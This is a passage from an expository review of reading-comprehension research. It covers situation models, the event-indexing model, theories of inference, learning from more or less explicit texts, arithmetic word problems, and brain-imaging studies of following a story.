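The timing of the inferences is harder to reconcile with how researchers usually simulate the theory. In the film-crew simulation, the modellers put DEAD(ACTRESS) into the network from the start, but Till and colleagues' readers seem to have needed up to a second to arrive at an idea like the earthquake. Perhaps the idea's activation builds up slowly during integration, or perhaps the idea comes from the separate inference step that no one has implemented. Till and colleagues describe three steps: activating the senses of a word, selecting one, and elaborating on it.

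The results also fit other theories. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *Lexical processing and the mechanism of context effects in text comprehension*, compared construction-integration with the rival Lexical Distance model and found that both can explain some well-known effects of priming and ambiguity, though by different mechanisms. The single process Frank suggests, which gradually concentrates on what fits the context, would produce the same rise and fall of "candy".

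There is also evidence that context acts earlier than Kintsch supposed. Hess, Foss and Carroll (1995) had people name the last word of a sentence. According to Zwaan and Radvansky, their speed depended on how well the word fitted the situation, not just on its associations with the words before it. *Discourse representations guide alternative set activation* reports three studies with the Maze task, in which people work through a sentence by choosing the right next word at each step. If readers first activate words by association and only then use context to choose among them, the effects of association should come first, but the two effects appeared together. These studies concerned words that contrast with one in the text, as "pear" contrasts with "apple" in "she bought only the apple", so they bear on ambiguous words only indirectly. But experiments that tracked eye movements and brain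 waves also found early effects of the wider story. In those experiments, word associations had reliable effects at the very earliest stage only when there was no coherent story around the words. Readers probably do consider irrelevant meanings briefly, but context probably has some influence before they have done so.

### Where the character is

Other experiments used probes to test whether readers follow the situation or only the text. In a study by Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), people read about John, who either puts on his sweatshirt before going jogging or takes it off. Two sentences later, "sweatshirt" appeared as a probe. People were slower to recognize it if John had taken it off, although the word was equally far back in both versions. In another experiment, people read a later sentence referring back to the sweatshirt faster if John was still wearing it. The textbase doesn't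 explain these differences, because both versions have the same number of propositions with the same overlap. The situations do differ, since the sweatshirt either goes with John or stays behind.

Not everyone seems to do this. According to Richter and Singer, in *Discourse updating*, Radvansky and Copeland (2001) first tested how well people could pick out sentences that fitted the situation in a text. The sweatshirt effect was largely limited to those who scored highest. The average in the 1987 experiment may therefore reflect a skill that only some readers have.

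Morrow, Greenspan and Bower (1987) studied how readers' access to objects in a story depends on the objects' distance from the character. People memorized the map of a building, such as a laboratory, including which objects were in which room, and then read about a character moving through it. At intervals the story stopped, and they had to say whether two objects were in the same room. They were fastest when the objects were in the character's current room, and slower for the room she had just left and for a room she must have passed through but that the story hadn't mentioned. The researchers propose that such rooms still stay somewhat more available to the reader than rooms she has not been near.

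In a later experiment, the character stayed in the reception room and thought that the library should be rearranged to make room for a display. Readers then responded faster to objects in the library. Their speed therefore depends on where the story directs their attention, which is usually, but not always, where the character is standing.

This research group and others repeatedly found similar results over the next decade, including in reading times for sentences that mention the objects. The effect did not carry over to a virtual version of the same building in a study cited in *Cross-codal integration of bridging-event information in narrative understanding* (Huff, Rosenfelder and colleagues, 2020). People who moved through the virtual building remembered objects in their current room best, but their memory for the other objects did not decline step by step with distance.

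It is also unclear how far the results of the map experiments apply to ordinary reading. The participants had learned the map by heart, and the experimenters kept asking them where things were. Zwaan and Radvansky concluded that there was no strong evidence that readers keep track of space unprompted. People can build a detailed spatial model when told to, but they then read much more slowly.

Readers do follow locations that matter to the plot. In 1996 Zwaan and three colleagues wrote a story about a woman named Christine, with one version placing a pushpin where she might step on it and the other placing it elsewhere. Readers recognized the word "pushpin" faster in the first version at each of three later points, even before the story revealed what happened. Other readers, thinking aloud, predicted that she would step on it. Similarly, listeners in Jahn's experiments with the turtle sentences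 built a spatial layout when it mattered for what caused what.

### The event-indexing model

Most of these experiments examine one aspect of a situation at a time, but the event-indexing model, which Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed in 1995, covers five. It treats a story as a series of events and assumes that readers track the time, place and cause of each, the goal behind it, and who is involved. The more of these dimensions a new event shares with the relevant part of the reader's model, the easier it should be to add.

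Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate this with a student, Peter, who takes an elevator to the fifth floor to hear what his professor thinks of his draft. The sentence "He went to talk to his professor" is easy to connect to the sentence about the elevator. "He" can only be Peter, the tense doesn't signal a jump in time, nothing indicates a change of place, and Peter took the elevator to have this conversation. A sentence about Peter's sister opening a shop in Lisbon a year later would break all these links.

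For time, the relevant part of the model is the most recent event in the story, which may not be in the previous sentence. For goals, it is a goal that the character has not yet reached, however long ago the text mentioned it. If Peter stops to chat with a fellow student on his way to see the professor, the reader still has Peter's goal in mind. Zwaan and Radvansky explain this with long-term working memory. In their account, the reader keeps a cue to the goal in short-term memory and drops it when Peter reaches the goal or replaces it.

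Zwaan, Magliano and Graesser (1995) timed people reading short stories. Readers took longer over a sentence if it jumped ahead in time or had no causal connection with what came before. If it did both, the delays added up. For example, if a jump in time added 200 milliseconds and a causal break added 300, a sentence with both would take about 500 milliseconds longer. This suggests that readers process time and causation separately. Zwaan, Radvansky and two colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. Zwaan and Radvansky call this partial support for the model, which predicts a delay for breaks in all five dimensions.

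*Judgements of relatedness.* The evidence for all five dimensions comes from a different task. In *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995), people grouped verbs from stories they had read. The chance that they grouped two verbs together rose almost linearly with the number of dimensions the two events shared. Each dimension had an effect that the wording of the text and the ordinary associations between the verbs did not explain. But people grouped the verbs after reading, so the task has the same weakness as a recall test.

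### An hour later

The most detailed evidence is about time. In a 1996 study by Zwaan, people read stories in which the next event happened "a moment later", "an hour later" or "a day later". One story is set at a reception, which can easily last an hour but not a day. The versions differ by a single word, and theories that disagree about what readers track make different predictions about how hard the next sentence is to read.

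| What readers track | A moment later | An hour later | A day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overlap between sentences | easy | easy | easy |
| Whether the reception is still going on | easy | easy | hard |
| Whether one event directly follows another | easy | hard | hard |
| Both of the last two | easy | harder | hardest |

The results matched the third row. After the time phrase, readers recognized a word from earlier in the story fastest if only a moment had passed in the story, and their speed did not differ reliably between an hour and a day. When Zwaan tested their memory afterwards, the events before and after the phrase were also more closely connected if only a moment separated them. The 1978 model, which connects sentences by overlap alone, predicts no difference here.

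Earlier results had favoured the second row. Anderson, Garrod and Sanford (1983) found that readers of a story set in a cinema had more trouble with a reference to the projectionist when six hours had passed in the story than when ten minutes had. Zwaan and Radvansky point out that after six hours the character has probably also left the cinema, so the difference may be due to place as well as time. Richter and Singer describe an example with no such change of place. In a story about the start of a marathon, people read that it began to rain faster when the rain starts half an hour later than when it starts three days later. This fits the second and fourth rows but not the third, which predicts no difference between one gap and a longer one, so it conflicts with Zwaan's result.

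The passage of time in the story also matters when the amount of text stays the same. Carreiras and colleagues (1997) had people read about Marta, who either works as an economist now or worked as one in the past. Readers recognized "economist" faster if it was her present job, whether the probe came one, two or three sentences later.

### Causes and characters

How closely two sentences are related as cause and effect influences reading time and recall differently. Myers, Shinjo and Duffy (1987) had people read pairs of sentences that were closely related, moderately related or unrelated in this way. The more closely related the sentences, the faster people read the second one. But when people were later shown the first sentence and asked to recall the second, they did best with the moderately related pairs. Myers and colleagues proposed that readers have to work out the connection in a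 moderately related pair, and that this extra thought makes the pair easier to remember. Closely related pairs don't require the extra thought, and with unrelated pairs it doesn't produce a connection. When Duffy and colleagues had people write a linking sentence for every pair, the moderately related pairs lost their advantage. From the recall scores alone, one might have concluded that moderately related sentences are the easiest to connect.

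Readers also use what they know about characters, including stereotypes. After "The baby-sitter settled down to watch a video", they are slower to read that "he" heard the baby crying than that "she" did.

Zwaan and Radvansky acknowledge that the event-indexing model is incomplete. It counts how many links two events share, but doesn't record which event came first, which caused the other, or which goal serves another. It also treats the dimensions as independent, whereas readers of "John fell; he stepped on the banana peel" use the cause to work out the order. Still, it predicts with some accuracy how strongly two events are linked in memory. That could be useful for construction-integration, where modellers usually choose the link strengths for each text but could instead set them by counting shared dimensions.

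### Mary's cheeseburger

In an experiment by Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), people read about a woman named Mary, who was described as either a vegetarian or a junk-food fanatic. Several sentences later, Mary ordered a cheeseburger. People took longer to read this sentence if she had been described as a vegetarian. Nothing in the neighbouring sentences conflicted with her order, so the slowdown shows that what people had learned about Mary earlier affected how they read the sentence.

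Researchers have found the same effect with other kinds of contradiction. In one story, Jane is waiting either inside her health club or outside the door, and readers are slower to read "The instructor came in" if she is outside. In another, Claudia is waiting for Markus on a railway platform, and readers are slower if her train was due to arrive after his. Richter and Singer describe the evidence as highly consistent across the dimensions of a situation.

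The story about Jane can be reconciled with the finding that readers don't track space unprompted. Readers of the story only need to know whether Jane is inside or outside, whereas the map experiments required them to know a floor plan. Zwaan and Radvansky similarly assume that readers always set a story in some place and time, but work out how things are arranged there only when they have a reason to.

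The slowdown does not show how readers dealt with the contradiction. They might have decided that Mary was no longer a vegetarian or that she was ordering for someone else, or they might have been briefly puzzled and read on.

### How much readers infer unprompted

By the early 1990s psychologists agreed that readers make some inferences as they read, but disagreed about how many. In 1992 McKoon and Ratcliff proposed the minimalist hypothesis, that readers without a special goal automatically make only the inferences that are needed to connect nearby sentences or that rest on information that comes to mind quickly and easily. On their view, anything more takes deliberate effort. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso replied in 1994 with the constructionist theory, that readers want to know why things happen and why the text mentions them. According to this theory, readers routinely infer the causes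 of events and the goals behind actions, and try to make the story coherent as a whole.

Both sides accept bridging inferences, which take measurable time in pictures as well as text. Huff and colleagues showed 82 students wordless picture stories about a boy, a dog and a frog. When the picture connecting two events was left out, the students looked longer at the next picture, which replicated a result by Magliano and colleagues. When a short text replaced the missing picture, they took about as long as they did with nothing there, probably because switching from pictures to words takes effort too.

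Neither theory expects readers to infer every detail. When people read that Roger went to the grocery store, they infer that he wanted to buy groceries but not that he drove there. The constructionist theory predicts this because only the goal explains the trip. A minimalist can answer that the purpose of going to a grocery store comes to mind very easily. Readers usually don't infer instruments such as Norm's hammer either, though Truitt and Zwaan (1998) found an exception. Readers took longer to say that "hammer" had not been in the text after "Jason began pounding the nails into the board" than after "Jason pounded the nails into the board". They seem to have the hammer more in mind while Jason is still using it.

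Readers also make some predictions, but they don't necessarily keep them. Early studies suggested that when readers learn that a businessman hasn't noticed a banana peel, they don't predict that he will slip. But Keefe and McDaniel (1993) found that readers responded faster to a word for the predicted outcome right after a sentence of this kind, though not one sentence later. Kintsch would expect this, since integration drops inferences that nothing else supports. Two experiments can therefore produce conflicting results about whether readers make an inference just because one tested a few seconds later than the other.

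Whether readers make an inference also depends on why they are reading. After reading that Terry was unhappy with his dental health and phoned the dentist, people answer "Do dentists require appointments?" faster than after reading that he was unhappy with his dental bill. They have presumably inferred why he phoned. Singer and Halldorson (1996) found that the difference disappeared when people were proofreading. This is awkward for the minimalist hypothesis, because the inference that connects these two adjacent clauses should be automatic. But proofreaders may not have been trying to understand the text, in which case the result is little evidence for or against either theory.

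The example of Mary's cheeseburger seems to clearly support the constructionists, because the cheeseburger contradicts a detail given several sentences earlier. The minimalists' best reply draws on memory-based text processing, in which each new sentence automatically brings back related material from memory. "Cheeseburger" brings back "vegetarian", and the reader notices the clash without having tried to keep Mary's character in mind.

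The story of the captain who leaves an unfinished inventory on his desk is a better test. If readers keep unfinished goals in mind, they should remember the inventory whether or not the text mentions the desk again. Albrecht and Myers (1995) found that returning the captain to his desk brought the inventory back to readers' minds, but less so when the sentence didn't mention the desk. This favours the passive account. But that account has a problem too, because the Resonance model, which simulates the process, failed on this story once Frank and colleagues gave it general knowledge.

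Other findings are hard to explain by word cues alone. If Betty decides to knit her mother a sweater, the goal is more available to readers until she finishes the sweater than afterwards, although the word "sweater" should be an equally good cue in both cases. A finished goal is still more available than neutral information. People also remember an object less well after leaving the room it was in than after going the same distance within one large room. Richter and Singer think this result, too, may be incompatible with a purely memory-based account.

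Neither theory in its strict form fits all of these findings. In *Cognitive Processes in Discourse Comprehension*, van den Broek and Helder (2017) propose that each is right about part of what readers do. Passive retrieval happens with every sentence, and readers make an effort of their own only if the result falls short of their standards of coherence, meaning how well, and in what respects, they need the text to hang together. These standards differ between people and depend on a reader's purpose, interest in the topic and tiredness. On this account, "vegetarian" comes back to everyone who reads about the cheeseburger, but only some readers stop to work out why Mary ordered it.

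This would explain why proofreaders don't infer why Terry phoned the dentist, and perhaps why only the most skilled readers keep track of John's sweatshirt. But it could explain almost any other result equally well, because a researcher can always say afterwards that the readers' standards were high or low. To test it, someone would have to measure or set readers' standards beforehand and predict which inferences they will make.

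## Learning experiments on what readers can do afterwards

Reading times show what people work out while they read, but not whether they can use it a week later, which is what teachers want to know. Kintsch worked on this question for much of his career.

### The baby with a septal defect

In *Text Comprehension, Memory, and Learning* (1994), Kintsch distinguished remembering a text from learning from it. Readers remember a text if they can reproduce or paraphrase it, but they have learned from it if they can use its content in a new setting, for example to solve a problem the text never mentions.

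His example is a two-sentence passage about babies with a septal defect, whose blood can't get rid of enough carbon dioxide through the lungs and therefore looks purple. The textbase is roughly:

- P1: HAVE(BABY, SEPTAL-DEFECT)
- P2: NOT(GET-RID-OF(BLOOD, CARBON-DIOXIDE, LUNGS))
- P3: PURPLE(BLOOD)
- P4: WHEN(P1, P2)
- P5: THEREFORE(P2, P3)

A reader who has stored these propositions can recall and summarize the passage, even if she doesn't know what a septum is. If asked why the blood is purple, she can also answer that it contains too much carbon dioxide.

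To build a situation model, she needs to know something about the heart. Its right side pumps dark, used blood to the lungs. The blood returns bright red to the left side, which pumps it out to the body. The septum is the wall between the two sides. If it has a hole, used blood can leak across and go back to the body without passing through the lungs.

If asked whether the baby has diseased lungs, a reader with only the textbase may well guess yes, since the lungs are the only organ the passage mentions. A reader with the situation model can answer that the lungs may be healthy, because the trouble is that some of the blood never reaches them. She can also work out that a surgeon should close the hole.

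Kintsch thought that learning takes more than ordinary comprehension. *From comprehension to learning and back again* (2024) explains that, in his view, readers learn only if they go beyond a basic situation model, which takes effort and often a deliberate decision. For example, someone can follow the story of Horace's picnic perfectly well without learning anything from it.

### Texts with gaps

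A writer can make a text easier by stating the links that readers would otherwise have to infer. Britton and Gülgöz (1991) used Kintsch's model to find the places in a text that require an inference, and rewrote the text there. According to Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022), an article for editors, such revisions significantly helped college students understand the text.

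McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Songer and Walter Kintsch (1996) asked in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* whether this is true for every reader. In their first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and those with the more coherent and more explanatory versions did better. For the second experiment, the researchers also took account of how much each student already knew about the topic, heart disease. They wrote four versions of the text by combining two kinds of change:

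- To make neighbouring sentences easier to connect, they replaced pronouns with nouns, reused the same words for the same things, and tied new concepts to familiar ones.
- To make the whole easier to follow, they added headings and sentences that related each paragraph to the topic.

One version had both kinds of change, one had neither, and the other two had one each. In the septal-defect passage, an explicit version would explain what the septum is and how blood gets past the lungs, while a version with gaps would leave the reader to work this out.

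Students who knew little about the topic learned more from the explicit text. Students who knew more about it learned more from the text with the most gaps. The result depended on how the researchers tested them:

| Task | What the student does | Level it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | writes down what she remembers | textbase |
| Text-based questions | answers from something the text states | textbase |
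| Inference questions | connects statements, or adds knowledge to them | situation model |
| Problem solving | applies the content to a new case | situation model |
| Keyword sorting | groups terms from the topic by how they belong together | situation model |

The knowledgeable students benefited from the gaps mainly on the tasks that measure the situation model. McNamara and colleagues attributed this to the extra work that gaps require. In construction-integration terms, a reader who has to bridge a gap retrieves items from her own knowledge, and these join the network and link the new information to what she already knew. If the text supplies the bridge, she can read on without retrieving anything. A reader who lacks the relevant knowledge cannot bridge the gap.

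Mannes and Kintsch had found something similar in 1987, when they gave students an outline to study before reading an article. Students whose outline followed the article's order remembered the article better. Those whose outline arranged the same topics differently did better on problems that required them to use the material, presumably because they had to reconcile the two arrangements.

### Attempts to repeat the result

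Editing Research advises teachers who want students to process and apply concepts to choose reading that suits this goal. Choosing texts with gaps based on the 1996 experiment alone would be risky. In *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) reviewed the work of McNamara and her colleagues and found three patterns on measures of the situation model. In some comparisons, the coherence of the text made no difference. In others, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, while less knowledgeable readers did equally well with both. The two groups benefited from opposite versions only in some of the 1996 results.

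Long and colleagues measured the effect another way. They tested 108 students on their knowledge of *Star Trek* and had each read summaries of six episodes. Some students got versions that explained, for example, that Deanna Troi is the ship's counselor and a telepath. Others got versions that called one man "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without explaining that these are the same person. In a recognition test, the students said whether they recollected reading each sentence they recognized or only knew that they had read it. Knowledge and coherence jointly affected recollection, and in a second experiment they again affected recollection but not the vaguer sense of familiarity. Long and colleagues take recollection as a mark of the situation model and familiarity as a mark of the textbase. But this memory test doesn't show that anyone could do more with the story afterwards.

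O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) added reading skill to the design, with 143 college students. Among students who knew a lot about the subject, the less skilled readers did better with the less explicit text, and the skilled readers did better with the explicit one. Perhaps skilled readers look for connections whether or not the text has gaps, so they don't need gaps to prompt them. As in an earlier study by McNamara, knowledge changed the effect of the text only on questions about what the text stated, but the theory predicts that change on the inference questions.

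The effect has also appeared in children, though only for stories. In *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, students read stories and science texts in more and less explicit versions, and those who knew more understood the stories better in the less explicit versions.

The largest of these tests found almost no difference in scores between more and less explicit texts. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020), which McNamara co-wrote, 511 high school students took one of two assessments, on ecosystems or women's suffrage, that required them to combine several sources. On ecosystems, students averaged 46.1 percent with the more explicit texts and 45.3 percent with the others. On women's suffrage, they averaged 33.9 and 34.4 percent. The effect of the version didn't depend on what students knew. Knowledge itself predicted scores well,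 and on ecosystems the strongest predictor was conceptual knowledge, the ability to apply facts rather than list them.

McCarthy and colleagues suggest some reasons why they did not replicate the earlier result. They had changed the texts without checking whether the changes bore on the questions, they left long passages inside the questions unrevised, and the assessment guided students through the material, which may have made up for the gaps. These reasons are plausible, but teachers cannot rely on an effect that disappears under such conditions.

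There is better evidence for the more general idea that the right amount of help depends on the learner. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Beginners learned about half a standard deviation more from teaching with a lot of support, while people who already knew the subject learned more with little support. Most of this evidence concerns ways of teaching, and the wording of a text is only one kind of support.

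Other experiments vary how well the text matches the reader's knowledge, rather than how many gaps it contains. Wolfe, Kintsch and others (1998) used latent semantic analysis to measure how similar readers' knowledge of the circulatory system was to the text they read. People learned most when the similarity was intermediate. Wolfe and Mienko (2007), in *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, tested this with 90 students, who answered 17 questions about the circulatory system before and after studying a text for five minutes. Some read a story about a man who shrinks himself, gets sucked into a woman's body, and escapes through her lungs by clinging to a carbon dioxide molecule. Others read one of two textbook-style passages with the same facts.

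Students in the middle range of prior knowledge improved most after reading the story or one of the textbook passages. Students who knew more beforehand remembered more of the textbook passages, but prior knowledge made no difference to how much they remembered of the story. These different patterns are good evidence that remembering and learning are separate, although students who start with a high score also have less room to improve.

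### Marbles

Arithmetic word problems are useful here because the researcher knows exactly what the situation model should be. In *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems* (1983), Kintsch and James Greeno worked out how a child might get from the words to the sum. In the simplest case, Joe has three marbles, Tom gives him five more, and the question is how many Joe has now. The child turns each sentence into propositions and uses them to build sets of marbles, each with an owner, a number and a role. Joe's three marbles are the starting set and Tom's five are the transfer set. The question is about the result set, so the child knows to add.

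The child builds a textbase and, alongside it, a problem model, which is the situation model for this kind of text. If Joe has three marbles and Tom has five, and the question is how many they have altogether, no sentence states that Joe's marbles are part of a larger set. The child has to infer this, and the inference goes into the problem model but not the textbase. If the text includes the detail that Tom's marbles are blue, that goes into the textbase but doesn't affect the problem model.

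Kintsch concluded that a child can fail to solve a word problem because she doesn't understand the arithmetic, doesn't know how to apply it to the particular wording, or has to keep too much in mind at once. In *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, Charles Fletcher later turned Kintsch and Greeno's full theory into a computer program. The program shows that the theory's steps are sufficient to solve such problems, but not that children follow them.

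Children often fail word problems even when they can do the arithmetic. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) cite a marbles story that only 27 percent of first graders solved, although all of them could do the same sum in numbers. The data come from *The Role of Understanding in Solving Word Problems* (Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues, 1988), in which children recalled problems before or after solving them and made up the final question for incomplete ones. Children who solved a problem tended to recall its structure accurately. Those who got it wrong had often correctly answered a different problem, the one they thought they had heard.

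Suppose a problem says that Joe has three marbles and Tom has five more marbles than Joe, then asks how many Tom has. A child who takes this to mean that Tom has five marbles will answer five because she has misunderstood the situation, even though her arithmetic is fine. Cummins and colleagues reproduced the children's errors in a simulation by changing how it interpreted language while leaving its knowledge of sets alone.

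A problem by Hudson, which Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020) discuss in *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, is evidence against the view that young children struggle with comparison problems because they lack the idea of comparing two sets. Suppose there are five birds and three worms. Children find it hard to say how many more birds there are than worms, but easy to say how many birds won't get a worm. The numbers and the subtraction are the same in both questions, but in the second the child can imagine each bird taking a worm and count the birds left over.

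Adults make similar mistakes. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems*, gas costs $1.13 a gallon at ARCO, which is 5 cents less than at Chevron, and students have to find the price of five gallons at Chevron. They are 16 times more likely to get this wrong than if the problem describes Chevron as 5 cents more expensive. The word "less" suggests subtraction, which gives $5.40 instead of the correct $5.90.

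Pupils can also get right answers without a model of the situation, because a rule such as "add when you see 'altogether'" works for many school problems. Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure (1994) tested for this with pairs of problems. In one pair, which the Colorado Department of Education reprints, four grandchildren share 14 chocolate bars in one problem and 18 balloons in the other. Dividing gives each child 3½ chocolate bars, which is sensible, but it also gives 4½ balloons, and half a balloon is useless. Another problem asks for the temperature when someone mixes a jug of water at 80 degrees with a jug at 40. A pupil who adds gets 120 degrees, which is hotter than either jug. The vast majority of pupils answered such problems by routine, without considering what would really happen.

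### Teaching children to look for clues

If many reading failures come from missing or wrong situation models, teaching children to build better ones should help. Bos, De Koning and colleagues (2016) tested this with Dutch third and fourth graders in *Training Inference Making Skills Using a Situation Model Approach Improves Reading Comprehension*. Over four weeks, 67 children had eight half-hour lessons, presented as detective training, while 51 others had their usual reading lessons. The trained children practised finding clues and combining them. For example, they read that Peter brings out a cake with lit candles and is curious about his little sister's present, and had to infer that it is her birthday. They also learned to search backwards and forwards in a text and to use what they already knew.

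The researchers tested the children before and after training with very short stories, each paired with a possible title. In one story, a flight attendant serves a passenger red wine and the plane hits severe turbulence. To accept "wine spilled" as a title, a child has to infer the spill, though other versions of the story mention it. After training, the trained children took longer over titles that required an inference and judged more of them correctly. The control group did not improve in this way. On titles that repeated or paraphrased the story, the change in accuracy did not differ between the groups.

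The trained children also gained more on a standard Dutch reading test, and they enjoyed reading more. The gain on the reading test is more interesting because the lessons hadn't used its texts. But the effects are small. The training accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how much reading scores changed and about 3 percent for the inference titles, and both effects were barely significant.

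The design also allows other explanations for the gain. The researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual children, and not at random. The trained children worked in groups of five or six with specially prepared assistants, while the others stayed with their own teachers, so some of the gain may come from the extra attention. The last test came within two weeks of the final lesson, so we know little about whether the skill lasts.

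### What new tasks can show

Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, suggest that teachers use the two levels to classify tests and study habits. Repeating material in much the same form draws on the textbase, while transferring it to new situations draws on the situation model. In a survey they cite, students who highlighted or looked over their notes tended to have lower exam scores, while those who explained problems or took practice exams tended to have higher ones. The survey shows a correlation, which may arise because stronger students choose better habits.

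Wolfe and Bowdle's example from mathematics has more evidence behind it, including a randomized trial. Students who practise a mix of problem types do worse at first than students who practise one type at a time, but they do better on new problems, or a week later. Wolfe and Bowdle describe this as building a situation model of several related formulas. Strictly, knowing which formula suits which kind of triangle is general knowledge, which is closer to a schema. The result still shows that good performance on familiar problems can hide a lack of understanding.

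Flexible use of a text's content in new tasks is the strictest behavioural sign of a situation model, because the reader can't copy the answer from the text. But a reader can still succeed without having built a model while reading. She may have known the answer already, which is why Wolfe and Mienko tested their students beforehand. She may have a rule that happens to fit, like the pupils who add whenever they see "altogether". The task may be less new than it looks, because a student has practised many like it or a machine has trained on millions. Or the reader may have stored only the textbase and worked out the situation when the question came. Her answer would then show that she can build a model, but not that she had built it while reading.

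Failing a question is also weak evidence that a reader lacks a situation model. The readers in Perrig and Kintsch's study had a usable model of the town, but did worse on questions in a different form from the description they had read.

A researcher can rule out many of these alternatives by changing a fact in the question so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. In Kintsch's example, used blood leaks from the right side of the heart to the left. The researcher could then tell the reader that another baby's left side pumps harder, so the blood leaks the other way, as it does in most babies with a hole in the septum. A reader who has only memorized that a septal defect makes the blood purple will say that this baby's blood is purple too, but one who can trace the blood's path will see that the leaking blood has already been to the lungs and that the blood going out to the body is still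 red.

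## Brain studies of following a story

If following a story takes more than working out what its sentences state, it should engage parts of the brain beyond those that process sentences. Most studies of this question use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve cell activity. The scanner measures these changes every second or two throughout the brain, in cubes a few millimetres across.

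In construction-integration theory, the textbase and the situation model consist of the same kind of proposition, so a single brain system could hold both. But a system that holds the situation model should be recognizable by its activity, which should depend on what happened earlier in the story and be much the same whether the story is told in words or shown on film.

### The language network

*The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes the language network as a set of strongly interconnected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The network responds to speech and writing but not to arithmetic or music, and damage to it impairs language.

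The network's exact position varies from person to person, so researchers often locate it in each participant with a short test. Participants read sentences such as "Diane visited her mother in Europe but could not stay for long" and strings of invented words such as "tuping" and "cusarists". The areas that respond more to the sentences than to the invented words make up the network.

This network could be where the brain forms something like a textbase. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that the network responds similarly to a sentence, its paraphrase, and its translation, so the response doesn't depend on the exact wording. The network also responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. The first sentence can be written out as propositions, but no situation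 fits them.

### Shuffling a story

In 2011, Lerner, Honey and colleagues tested which brain areas depend on the earlier part of a story (*Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*). People in the scanner heard a seven-minute true story from a live storytelling event. They also heard versions with the story's 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs in random order, and a version played backwards. Each version had 11 listeners.

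The researchers then compared activity in the same brain area across listeners. If an area's activity tracks the story, it should rise and fall at the same moments in everyone. If the area can't process the input, the timing will differ from person to person. The areas that first process sound responded reliably to every version, even the backward one. Others responded reliably only when at least the sentences were intact, and some parietal and frontal areas only when people heard whole paragraphs in a meaningful order.

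Blank and Fedorenko (2020), in *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, located the language network in each of 19 people and used the same story. All the network's regions were sensitive to information in both words and sentences, and they did not differ reliably in how much of the story they took in at a time. Electrodes inside the skull, however, picked up three kinds of response within the network, with spans of about one, four and six words. Either way, the language network works on short stretches of language, and some other system has to keep track of the story.

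### The default network

The leading candidate is the default network. It includes the angular gyrus in the parietal lobe, the posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus on the inner surface of the hemispheres, and the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. It is active when people lie in the scanner with nothing to do, and researchers long associated it with mind wandering and thoughts about oneself. But *Brain network reconfiguration for narrative and argumentative thought* cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which coherent narratives activated regions that coincide with this network more than the same sentences did in random order.

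Simony, Honey and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic reconfiguration of the default mode network during narrative comprehension*, studied the network with the same seven-minute story. They scanned 36 people listening to the original, 18 listening to the shuffled paragraphs, 36 listening to the shuffled words, and another 36 at rest. Within any one brain, activity in the parts of the default network rises and falls together even when the person isn't listening to anything. To isolate the effect of the story, the researchers correlated activity in one region of one listener's brain with activity in other regions of all the other listeners' brains. Private thoughts, breathing and heartbeat don't coincide across people, so the correlation that remains must come from what they all heard.

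By this measure, the regions were most strongly coupled for the original story, less so for shuffled paragraphs and hardly at all for shuffled words. The coupling disappeared at rest. The pattern of coupling was almost the same in two separate groups of 18 people who heard the original story, with a correlation of .88, and it changed from one part of the story to the next. Using only this pattern, a program was right 42 percent of the time about which of 14 half-minute segments a group was hearing, compared with 7 percent for guessing.

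Simony and colleagues also compared coupling during each paragraph when it was in its proper place and when the story was shuffled. In the auditory areas, coupling was much the same in both versions, but in the default network it depended on what had come before. Another 30 people heard the story outside the scanner and then filled in 40 blanks in a transcript. They remembered more from the parts during which the default network had been more strongly coupled in the scanned listeners (a correlation of .6).

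The coupling may be linked to memory because it reflects how well listeners were fitting events together, or because exciting passages both hold everyone's attention and are easier to remember. *Tripartite organization of brain state dynamics underlying spoken narrative comprehension* (2025) compares listeners instead of passages. People's brains moved among three states during a story, one of them dominated by the default network. Listeners whose brains changed state more nearly in step with the best-performing listener's recalled the story better afterwards, but attention could explain this too.

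Shuffling paragraphs also disrupts the textbase, because it separates propositions that would otherwise follow one another. Shuffling experiments therefore show that the default network depends on a long coherent stretch of the story, but not whether it represents the text or the situation.

### The same story as a film

Films help separate the two, because a film has no wording and no textbase. *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008) had already used silent films, played forwards, backwards and in scrambled pieces, and found that some brain areas depend on long stretches of film too.

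Baldassano, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, compared people who watched a 24-minute film with people who listened to an 18-minute spoken account of it. They assumed that activity in a brain region moves through a series of stable patterns, one for each event in the story. Their program finds where one pattern gives way to the next without using any information about what happens in the story.

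The program found the film's sequence of patterns again in the listeners' angular gyrus and posterior medial cortex, among other regions, but not in the early auditory cortex, which responds to sounds that differ between the two versions. In listeners who had already seen the film, the patterns ran ahead of those in people new to the story, as if these listeners were expecting the next event.

In a second data set, from a 50-minute film, patterns in visual areas changed quickly, while those in the higher regions often lasted more than a minute. Four people independently divided the film into scenes wherever the place, topic or time shifted. In all four regions tested, the patterns changed near these scene boundaries more often than expected by chance, and the match was closest in the posterior medial cortex. When viewers later retold the film from memory, the same patterns reappeared in the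 posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus.

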